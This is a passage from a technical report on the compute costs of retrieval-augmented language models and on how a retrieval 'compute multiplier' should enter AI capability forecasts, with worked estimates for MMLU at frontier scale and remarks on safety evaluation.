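For the three smallest generators, indexing the largest datastores took more compute than training the generator. Most of the improvement in perplexity came with a datastore of one token per parameter. Indexing a datastore of that size would take about 0.6 times as much compute as training for the smallest generator, and 0.04 times as much for the largest. An encoder the size of the one used for MassiveDS would reduce the compute for indexing by another factor of 45, though it might find worse passages. Developers can also share one index among many generators.

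Keyword search needs no neural network to build its index. At the other extreme, some systems have a language model read the whole collection and extract a graph of people, things and relationships. Wang and colleagues estimate that one such system, HippoRAG 2, would process 2.9 billion tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model to index their full collection of 601 million tokens. This would take about 1.6×10²⁰ operations, roughly 200 times as many as their vector index. Another, LightRAG, would need about 102 billion tokens and take one machine about four years. Despite the extra computation, HippoRAG 2 scored lower than keyword search on the largest collection it indexed (41.0 compared with 55.2).

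Storage depends mainly on compression. Singh and colleagues compressed the vectors for 20 billion tokens to 3.0 GB, and the cluster centres take up another 1.1 GB. The text itself can take up to 80 GB. MassiveDS has 72 times as many tokens, and Shao and colleagues did not compress its vectors. With passages of about 340 tokens, it has roughly 4.2 billion vectors of 768 numbers each. These take up about 13 TB at four bytes per number, and the text adds almost 6 TB.

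### When a small generator loses its advantage

Building a datastore takes compute once, but searching it and reading the results takes compute for every question. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, turning a 128-token question into a vector takes about 2×10¹² operations. Reading the retrieved passages takes another 1.0×10¹³ for the 1-billion-parameter generator and 2.8×10¹³ for the 3-billion one. Over a million questions, these two steps use about 2% of the compute used to train either model. They would match the training compute after 45 to 50 million questions.

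A fairer comparison is with a larger generator that does as well without retrieval. Let the small generator have N₁ parameters and the large one N₂. Both process q tokens for the question, any examples and the answer, and the small one also reads r tokens of retrieved text. If a search takes s operations, the costs per question are:

- small generator with retrieval: 2·N₁·(q + r) + s
- large generator without retrieval: 2·N₂·q

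Llama-2 7B with MassiveDS beat Llama-2 13B without retrieval on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If both models trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 7B model took 7.2×10²² fewer operations to train, and building the datastore took less than 1% of that number. Three retrieved passages of 256 words each come to about 1,000 tokens. If the question, examples and answer add 200 tokens, the 7B model uses 1.7×10¹³ operations per question, and an exact search through 4.2 billion vectors adds 0.65×10¹³. The 13B model, which reads no retrieved passages, uses 0.5×10¹³. The 7B model with retrieval therefore uses 1.8×10¹³ more operations per question, which cancels the reduction in training after about 4 billion questions. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that total in 40 days.

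The result depends strongly on the difference in size. If searching costs little, the small generator is cheaper per question whenever

N₂/N₁ > 1 + r/q

Suppose a small generator reads 1,000 retrieved tokens and 200 others, while a large one reads only the 200. The small one uses less compute per question only if the large one is more than six times its size. Llama-2 13B is less than twice the size of Llama-2 7B. Pythia-12B is 12 times the size of Pythia-1B, which matched it on factual questions when given a datastore of 100 billion tokens. Pythia-1B takes less compute to train and to answer each question, even with an exact search, so its total compute stays lower however many questions it answers.

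Long answers also favour the small generator. For the two Llama models, the smaller one with retrieval uses less compute than the larger one on every question once q exceeds about 1,700 tokens. A model that reasons for several thousand tokens would pass this point, as long as the smaller model doesn't need to reason for longer than the larger one. But an organisation that downloads finished models doesn't spend compute on training them, so for short questions Llama-2 13B would use less compute from the start.

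Heavy searching uses up the savings in training compute much sooner. The next table shows this for the same difference in training compute, assuming a 7-billion-parameter generator reads as much text as the systems described above.

| Retrieved text per question | Extra operations per question | Questions until the savings are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Three passages (1,000 tokens) | 1.8×10¹³ | 4 billion |
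| 22 searches with five results each (56,000 tokens) | 9×10¹⁴ | 80 million |
| 5 million tokens | 7×10¹⁶ | 1 million |

The middle row is for a system that saves its processing of earlier results. A system that reread everything after each search would process about 650,000 tokens. These estimates leave out the extra computation needed to relate the tokens in a long context to one another. They also count reading and writing a token as the same amount of computation, although writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time.

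For questions that take 22 searches, a larger model without retrieval often could not answer, so the choice is between two generators that both search. If both read the same amount, the smaller one uses less compute. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter generator with twice the datastore matched the 8-billion-parameter one on Natural Questions. Both read the same number of chunks, so the smaller one needed about half the compute to process each prompt. But a smaller agent may have to search more. gpt-oss-20B at high effort beat gpt-oss-120B at low effort, but it ran 11 times as many searches, which more than cancels the sixfold difference in size.

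## Using the trends in capability forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capability start from training compute, because scaling laws connect it to performance. Forecasters can include other improvements by converting them into compute as well. They call the total effective compute:

effective compute = C · a^t · m

Here C is the compute used in training, a is the yearly improvement in algorithms, t is the number of years since a reference date, and m is the multiplier for retrieval. If m is 5, a system with retrieval performs like a model without retrieval that was trained with five times as much compute. The formula treats m as one number for all tasks and model sizes, but the experiments on retrieval don't support this.

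### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this conversion in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as tools and better prompts. Like Fang and colleagues' compute multiplier, their compute-equivalent gain is the training compute needed to match the improved system divided by the compute actually used.

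Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with a given improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. For retrieval, they used the version of RETRO that adds retrieval to an already trained model. All the RETRO models were trained on about 420 billion tokens, so the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters.

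| Test | Result | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 172 million parameters with retrieval beat 1.5 billion without | 8 |
| C4 web pages | 425 million with retrieval beat 7.5 billion without | 17 |
| WikiText-103 | 172 million with retrieval beat 7.5 billion without | 43 |
| News summaries, and predicting the last word of a passage | Almost no improvement | about 1 |

The paper's summary table gives the gain from retrieval as "more than 43" on WikiText-103 and lower on other datasets. But leaked text distorted RETRO's results most on WikiText-103, and on newly written articles retrieval helped less than a fourfold increase in parameters did. The definition of the gain also assumes that every model is trained with the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the smallest RETRO model had about 2,400 training tokens per parameter.

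Davidson and colleagues also covered two systems that can search. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, can use a search engine, a calculator and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, but the tools did not significantly improve its translations. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web, has a listed gain of 13. That gain comes from training it on eight times as many examples of people browsing, so the figure doesn't measure the value of browsing. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, the gain was above 220, but there the system also wrote several answers and picked the best.

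These results range from no gain to a gain of more than 200, so a forecaster can't use them to set a general multiplier for retrieval. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't mean an improvement is as useful overall as five times the training compute, because more training helps with almost everything. They also leave open how the gains change as models grow.

### Seven to 11 months of algorithmic progress

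Four of the five multipliers that Fang and colleagues published for MMLU lie between 2.9 and 5.3, so 3 to 5 is a reasonable range for exam questions at the scales they tested. Forecasters can compare this range with the rate at which algorithms improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that rate by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They modelled capability as

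capability = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, since models of one generation share the same training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

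At that rate, a multiplier of m is equivalent to 12·ln m / ln 6 months of algorithmic progress, which is 7.4 months for a multiplier of 3 and 10.8 months for a multiplier of 5.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give estimates of 4x, 5x and 20x a year, and the full range is 1x to 50x. Retrieval would be equivalent to 10 to 14 months of progress at 4x a year, but only four to six months at 20x. Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If so, an error in this rate affects a forecast far more than an error in the multiplier for retrieval, because the rate compounds every year.

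On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, a rate that includes the effect of larger training runs. A multiplier of 3 to 5 adds 0.18 to 0.27 units, or four to six months of progress at that rate. But the scale also covers coding and mathematics, where the multiplier may be quite different from the one for MMLU.

Adding retrieval raises performance once, and progress then continues from the higher level at the old rate. Retrieval increases the yearly rate of progress only if the multiplier m keeps rising, for example because search improves. Forecasters who multiply by m will count the gain twice if their trend is based on scores from systems that already use retrieval, because those scores include the benefit.

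### Extending the MMLU results to 10²⁶ operations

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. We therefore use 10²⁶ operations to represent frontier scale, though this is 136 times as many as Fang and colleagues used in their largest training run. This report's own calculations, below, show how little we can infer from the five models about that scale.

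One approach is to extend the fall in the published multipliers. They peak at 7.17, for a model trained with 1.90×10²² operations, and end at 2.88, for one trained with 7.34×10²³. On logarithmic axes, the line between these points has a slope of

(log₁₀ 2.88 − log₁₀ 7.17) / (23.87 − 22.28) = −0.25

The last point is 2.13 powers of ten below 10²⁶. The logarithm of the multiplier at 10²⁶ is therefore 0.459 − 0.25 × 2.13 = −0.07, so the multiplier is 0.84.

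Another approach uses the finding that retrieval removed about 23.2% of errors at every scale. The fitted curve for models without retrieval predicts an accuracy of 90.4% at 10²⁶ operations, or an error rate of 9.6%. Removing 23.2% of those errors leaves an error rate of 7.4%, or an accuracy of 92.6%. On the same curve, a model without retrieval would need 1.6×10²⁷ operations to reach 92.6%, so the multiplier is 16.

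Other assumptions that fit the five models give results in between:

| Assumption | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Multiplier at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the highest published multiplier to the last | 90.4% | 90.2% | 0.84 |
| Line fitted to all five published multipliers | 90.4% | 90.9% | 1.6 |
| Line fitted to the five corrected multipliers | 90.4% | 91.1% | 1.9 |
| Retrieval removes 31% of correctable errors | 90.4% | 91.5% | 3.1 |
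| Errors follow a power law, and retrieval removes 23% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 5.4 |
| Errors follow the fitted curve, and retrieval removes 23% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 16 |

The corrected multipliers use the curve to convert a model's accuracy both with and without retrieval. Correctable errors are those above the curve's minimum error rate of 5.9%. Retrieval removed 26% of the smallest model's correctable errors and 31% of the largest model's.

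Neither 0.84 nor 16 is a forecast. A multiplier below 1 would mean that retrieval made the model worse, which didn't happen with any of the five models. The line is also too steep, because the published multipliers are too high at its start and too low at its end.

The multiplier is as high as 16 because the curve has a maximum of 94.07%, and small improvements near that maximum take a great deal of extra training. For models trained with more than about 9×10²⁶ operations, removing 23% of the errors would raise accuracy above the maximum. No amount of extra training could match that, so the multiplier would be infinite, even though retrieval would add only about two percentage points.

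The two multipliers differ by a factor of 19, but the accuracies they predict differ by only 2.4 points, so MMLU is a poor test for telling them apart. The newsletter Understanding AI also points out that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, that GPT-4.1 had already scored 90.2% in 2025, and that AI companies have since stopped reporting their scores. A forecast of retrieval's value for frontier models needs a harder test, and should predict scores with and without retrieval before converting them into equivalent compute.

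### Task, metric and access to search

The multiplier can depend more on the task than on the size of the model. For Fang and colleagues' largest model, it was about four times as high on the group of subjects that includes medicine as on the humanities. A multiplier makes no sense for questions whose answers are in a private document or yesterday's news, because training on older text won't supply those answers, however much compute a developer uses.

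Forecasters also have to state their metric, because the same experiment can suggest different trends depending on whether we measure likelihood or accuracy, and whether we express gains in percentage points or as the share of errors removed.

If a test doesn't allow search, m is 1. If it does, the forecaster has to specify what the system can search and how much it may read, because both affect the score. Changing the rules partway through a series of scores makes progress falsely appear to accelerate. For example, if earlier models took a test without search and a newer one takes it with search, at a multiplier of 5, about six months of apparent progress on Ho and colleagues' scale would come from the change in rules.

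Growing the datastore probably adds little accuracy on common questions. If accuracy kept rising beyond the tested range at the rate seen over the last tenfold increase in MassiveDS, doubling the datastore every year would add about 0.4 points a year on Natural Questions for Llama-2 7B. Growth helps much more when it adds the documents needed to answer a particular set of questions.

### The supply of good text

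Training and retrieval draw on the same limited supply of text. In the 1.2-trillion-token corpus of Fang and colleagues, the best specialised sources were small, so the largest model had to be trained on some of them repeatedly. Its training covered Wikipedia (21.7 billion tokens) 3.6 times, Stack Exchange (11.8 billion) eight times and one mathematics collection (6 billion) 13 times, but the two large web collections less than once.

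Extending the experiment to 10²⁶ operations, at 20 training tokens per parameter, would require a model with about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training text, 15 times the size of the whole collection. Its developers would have to add lower-quality text, generate new text or reuse the text they had. Each of these could change how much the model learns from its training data, and therefore how much retrieval adds.

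A model usually learns less each time it trains on the same page, whereas a datastore can supply a single copy of that page for any number of questions. Retrieval may therefore become more valuable once developers have trained on all the good text they can find, because it can get more from that text. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the advantage of storing new text rather than the model's own training text generally approached zero as training tokens per parameter increased. For a heavily trained model, then, a datastore of its training text may be nearly as useful as one of similar new text.

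But the shortage also limits how far a datastore can usefully grow. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues added increasing amounts of general web text to their 22 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose only a little. When the datastore already included the pages SimpleQA cites as evidence, the extra web text slightly lowered accuracy. Better crawling could have found those pages, and would have helped more than another large sample of the same crawl.

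Forecasters who assume the datastore will grow tenfold therefore have to specify where the text will come from. New publications, licensed archives, private records and pages that crawlers currently miss could all add facts, but more copies of common web pages mostly would not.

### A constant, shrinking or growing multiplier

If the multiplier is the same at every scale, a system with retrieval reaches each level of performance with a fixed fraction of the training compute it would otherwise need. Retrieval then shifts the curve of performance against compute without changing its slope on a logarithmic axis. The best evidence for a constant multiplier is that retrieval removed a constant share of errors on MMLU, though this implies a constant multiplier only if errors without retrieval follow a power law. The corrected multipliers also barely change across the three largest models. InstructRetro's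 steady advantage in perplexity is further evidence, although it did not carry over fully to accuracy.

There is also good reason to think retrieval loses value as models grow, because larger models store more knowledge and leave fewer gaps for a datastore to fill. On most tests, Singh and colleagues found that retrieval reduced perplexity more for smaller and less-trained models, and CompactDS lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on GPQA. The published MMLU multipliers also fall. If they kept falling along the line with a slope of −0.25, every tenfold increase in training compute would be worth only a 5.6-fold increase to a system with retrieval.

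This argument is strongest for facts that appear often in training text. Leading models had already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Larger models have much less of an advantage for rare, recent or private information.

Other evidence, most clearly from search agents, suggests that better generators get more out of retrieval. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered almost seven times as many questions correctly as Qwen3-32B with the same collection and the same vector search. This comparison can't provide a multiplier, because the models differ in many ways besides size and it doesn't show what each would have scored without search. But it shows that a stronger model can find and use evidence that a weaker one misses with the same tools.

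*More compute, more capability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar pattern for computation at question time in general. It measured the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about two hours to 14 for the best models. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. AISI did not vary retrieval. It found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

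These findings are compatible because they concern different uses of retrieval. For exam questions answered after a single search, the best starting assumption within the tested range is that retrieval removes a constant share of errors, so the gain in points shrinks as models improve. For questions that take many searches, the gain may grow as models get better at planning searches and judging the results. A forecast that covers both kinds of question needs a separate estimate for each.

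Forecasters should also estimate the multiplier from models close in scale to the ones they are forecasting. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that is equivalent to 1.1 times the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times in one of 10²⁵. An estimate from small runs would miss most of the algorithm's benefit at the larger scale. For retrieval, an estimate from small models could be too high or too low.

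### What training-compute figures leave out

Training compute does not measure what a model can search, so a forecast based on training compute alone cannot predict gains from better retrieval. On BrowseComp-Plus, vector search and access to full documents roughly tripled GPT-4.1's accuracy compared with keyword search, while its training compute stayed the same.

The compute figure for the generator also leaves out the compute used to train the retriever, build the index and answer each question. Another company may supply some of that compute, for example when a model uses a commercial search engine.

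Pretraining loss has a similar limitation. Kaplan considers it a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows or show how well the finished model will search. Two models with the same loss could perform very differently with tools if just one of them has learned to write useful queries.

This affects safety decisions as well as forecasts. Because people can cheaply add retrieval and other tools to a finished model, Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. To judge how large the buffer should be, evaluators would need to test the model with the best search tools and documents its users could plausibly obtain. AISI recommends plotting results against the compute used to answer questions instead of reporting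 a single score. For systems that search, evaluators could draw a separate curve for each datastore and retriever to show how much of a model's performance depends on what it can look up.
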